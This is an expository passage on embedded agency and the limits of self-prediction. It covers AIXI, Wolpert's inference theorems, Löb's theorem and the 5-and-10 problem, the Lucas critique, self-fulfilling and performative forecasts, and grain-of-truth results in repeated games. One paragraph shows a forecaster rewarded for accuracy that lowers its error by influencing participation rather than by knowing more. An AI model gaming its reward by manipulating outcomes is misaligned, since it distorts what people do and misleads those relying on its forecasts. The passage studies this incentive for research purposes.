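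The argument fails if the rest of the world can't vary freely. If someone always fills the first square when the lamp is on and leaves it blank when the lamp is off, the notebook determines the state of the lamp. But then only four of the eight states can occur. So an agent can have a complete and reliable record of its world only if the world has no more possible states than the agent's memory.

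Having fewer possible states than the world doesn't limit how much an agent can know in condensed form. A few lines of code can print a million digits of π, and some programs print their own complete text. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) accept in *Embedded Agency* that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and starting conditions, though it could work out their consequences only very roughly.

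Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, and he can hold in his mind the whole game and every other game it might be. He affects it only through the controller and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she tries to affect. She has no fixed channels for observing and acting, she is smaller than her world, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it. She can also reason about herself and change herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded.

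Their example of a theory about Alexei is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed by adding planning to Solomonoff's method of prediction. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run AIXI, so none of those environments contains it. Emmy can't store even one hypothesis that is right in every detail, so her hypothesis class is misspecified from the start.

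### Predicting one's own answer

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change by fixed laws or partly by chance. The reasoning resembles the counting argument, because two states of the whole system can be alike in everything about the observer and differ elsewhere. An observer therefore can't measure the quantum correlations between itself and something outside it.

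The theorem doesn't imply that the observer will confuse any states that matter to it, or that nobody else could tell them apart. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts reaches a similar result by a different argument, and adds that a second observer could measure the first one's state but would have the same difficulty measuring its own.

David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem, asked what a device inside the universe can be guaranteed to get right. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, describes a device by two functions of u, the whole history of the universe. X(u) is the way the device is set up, including the question someone puts to it, and Y(u) is its answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a set-up x such that in every possible history with X(u) = x,

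Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

The definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

No device can infer its own answer. Suppose a machine shows a green light for yes and a red light for no, and we ask it whether the red light will come on. Either answer is wrong, because green means that the red light will come on and red means that it won't.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, illustrates a second theorem with two people. We ask Bob whether Alice's answer will be yes, and we ask Alice whether Bob's answer will be no. If Bob is right, their answers are the same, and if Alice is right, their answers are different, so at least one of them is wrong. In general, two devices can't infer each other if every way of setting up one is compatible with every way of setting up the other.

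Both proofs apply to Laplace's demon even in a deterministic universe, because neither depends on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power. Adding a second demon for the questions the first can't answer correctly wouldn't help, because the two demons together count as one device. Programming the correct answer into the device in advance would also fail, since its final answer would still be wrong.

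These limits apply only to guaranteed correctness about every possible quantity. Wolpert says that they often don't matter, because people usually want to know about particular quantities. For any single quantity, there is some possible device that infers it. A machine could predict every eclipse for a thousand years without contradicting either theorem, and anybody standing next to the machine with the two lights can see which light is on.

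An agent that does know what it will do can run into a different problem. Suppose it can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. A standard way to compare actions is to calculate the probability of an outcome B given an action A, which is P(A and B)/P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't do A, this formula gives 0/0, so the agent can't use it to calculate what would happen if it did A.

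Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that uses logic instead of probability and takes the $5. It searches for a proof of a sentence like "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5. P will then be true, because the agent gets $5 and logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, anyone who can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. So if the agent searches for long enough, it proves P and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant leave open how real agents manage to take the $10.

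### Inflation and unemployment

A model can also change the system it describes, because people act on models. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that governments can't use patterns in past data to predict the effects of a new policy if the policy will change the behaviour that produced the patterns.

His best-known example is inflation. When prices rise faster than firms expected, many firms mistake the general rise for extra demand for their own goods and hire more workers. Suppose that

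unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. As long as people expect inflation of 2 per cent, the data will show unemployment of 6 per cent when inflation is 2 per cent, 5 when it is 4, and 4 when it is 6. A government that sees this pattern may decide to keep inflation at 6 per cent in order to have unemployment of 4. It will succeed until people come to expect 6 per cent. Then unemployment returns to 6 per cent, and the inflation remains.

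Economists had found a pattern like this in data from several countries, and in the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps warned that it wouldn't last. In 1969 American unemployment was 3.5 per cent and inflation about 5.5 per cent. By 1975 unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation about 9 per cent. A sharp rise in the price of oil was partly responsible, so this wasn't a clean test of their warning.

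Lucas wanted economists to model things that a policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what firms can produce. In the example, the equation that includes expectations still holds after the policy changes, but the pattern in the old data doesn't. Economists still have to work out how people form their expectations, though, and a more detailed model may be wrong in new ways. Christopher Sims argued that most policy changes are of a kind people have seen before, so the old patterns still help predict their effects. That seems right when an interest rate changes by half a percentage point, but not when a government triples its inflation target.

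### Forecasts that come true

Suppose a city is about to start collecting food waste, and the council publishes a forecast that f per cent of households will take part. People are more willing to take part if they think others will, so the actual figure is

30 + 0.4f.

If the council forecasts that 30 per cent will take part, 42 per cent do. If it then forecasts 42 per cent, nearly 47 per cent take part. But if it forecasts 50 per cent, 50 per cent take part. We find this number by setting the forecast, f, equal to the outcome, so f = 30 + 0.4f, which gives f = 30/0.6 = 50. Like the point on Royce's map that lies on the spot it stands for, this forecast is correct even though it is part of what it describes.

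Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that a correct public forecast exists under quite general conditions. Let g(f) be the outcome when the forecast is f. Suppose that both lie between 0 and 100, and that g is continuous, so that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Then g(f) − f is at least zero when f = 0 and at most zero when f = 100. Because g is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some f from 0 to 100, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

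Numbers of people don't change continuously, but this matters little if the jumps are small. If raising the forecast by one person never changes the outcome by more than one person, at least one possible forecast is wrong by at most one person.

Large jumps in how people respond to a forecast are more serious. Suppose 80 people from a village go to the beach if the forecast is that 50 or fewer will go, and only 20 go if the forecast is higher. Then no forecast can be correct. The machine with the two lights has the same problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

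Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it by trial and error. If the outcome is 125 − 1.5f, the correct forecast is again 50. But a forecaster who starts at 52 and publishes the latest outcome each time will go from 52 to 47, 54.5, 43.25 and about 60, moving further from 50 at each step. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this process under the name performative prediction. They proved that repeatedly refitting a model to the data it has influenced settles down if, among other conditions, the data don't respond too strongly to the model. The response of 1.5 here is too strong, while the response of 0.4 in the food-waste example is weak enough.

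*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always predict such events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. It relies on outcome indistinguishability, which counts forecasts as accurate if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecasts. Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be far off on a given day. On the beach, a forecaster who tosses a coin each morning to choose between 50 and 51 will see 80 people on half the days and 20 on the others. The average attendance is 50, so the forecasts are about right on average, but each one is wrong by about 30. A test restricted to the days with a forecast of 50 would detect the problem.

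When a forecast affects the outcome, several forecasts can be correct, and a forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Suppose that 5 per cent of a bank's customers withdraw their money in a normal week, but that all of them will if they expect more than 20 per cent to. If customers believe the published forecast, a forecast of 5 per cent will be correct, and so will a forecast of 100 per cent. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used a sound bank ruined in this way to illustrate what he called the self-fulfilling prophecy.

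A forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy may have a reason to influence people. Suppose participation in the food-waste scheme varies by chance around 30 + 0.4f, where f is the forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.1f. The correct forecast is 50, which equals the average participation it produces, and its average squared error is 25. A forecast of 48.6 is slightly too low, but it makes participation less variable, so its average squared error is only 24.3. The improvement is small in this example, but the forecaster gains it by changing how many people take part, not by knowing more about them.

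### Players who learn about each other

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road while the builders, who can see the map, build the road to make the map wrong. Opponents in a game are often in this position. In rock-paper-scissors, each player tries to predict the other's next move and beat it. Game theorists deal with this by letting players choose at random. If each player picks each move with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Such a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But this solution assumes that the players already know each other's strategies, and doesn't explain how they could learn them.

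In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule, and always choose what seems best given those beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player starts by giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. This condition is called a grain of truth.

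Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example in which the players meet the condition. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, choosing each round whether to cooperate or defect. In any one round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or for ever, and will defect permanently after that round or after any defection. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, then defect for good. That reply is itself one of the strategies the players consider possible, so both have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever.

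This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat to the list, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who thinks the other may be using it can defect first, to be safe, and then cooperate in case the other is willing to do the same. No strategy on the list does this, so the players' best replies are no longer among the strategies they consider possible.

The same thing happens with far larger sets of strategies. Suppose Ann and Ben each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match. If Ann predicts Ben with a program that he can also run, he can always show the side that the program rates less likely. Putnam used this method to build a sequence that a given predictor never learns. Ben's best strategy therefore needs at least as much computing power as Ann's, and hers needs at least as much as his. If each tries to simulate the other in full,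 neither simulation finishes. John Nachbar, and separately Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that several reasonable requirements on players' beliefs can't all hold.

Leike and colleagues avoided this problem by using a reflective oracle. A program can ask this imaginary device whether any program, including itself and others that consult the oracle, will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

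Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then outputs 1 only if the reply is no. Always replying yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always replying no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle replies yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case a random reply is allowed. This solution was not available to the machine with the two lights, because it had to be right about which light would come on, while the oracle only has to be right about a probability.

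Leike and colleagues used the oracle to define a set of strategies that includes every strategy an ordinary computer can follow. It also includes the best replies of players who consider every strategy in the set possible. Their beliefs therefore have a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

Players may also have to learn the rules of the game, and then a grain of truth isn't enough. A player who believes that some move would cause a permanent loss may never try it, and so never find out that it is safe. Leike and colleagues therefore used players who follow Thompson sampling. From time to time, such a player picks one hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the player try things that it would otherwise avoid. Leike and colleagues proved that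 if every player follows this rule, play gets as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium.

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the earlier oracle-based result didn't quite solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, which was about ordinary Bayesian players in a game they know. Their paper solves that problem with the same kind of oracle. The players come to behave as if they were choosing at random in the right proportions, although Bayes' rule doesn't require them to randomize.

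The solution requires players with unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider reflective oracles an excellent approach to embedded agents, but call this requirement their main and serious limitation. The players must also consult the same oracle. The oracle's definition leaves its reply open in borderline cases, so part of the agreement between the players comes from the oracle rather than from anything they have learned.

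A computer can approximate a reflective oracle. The approximate answers eventually settle on the right ones, but there is no way to tell when they have settled. Two real players who stopped calculating at different points could therefore get different answers to the same question about each other, and the proofs don't cover this case.
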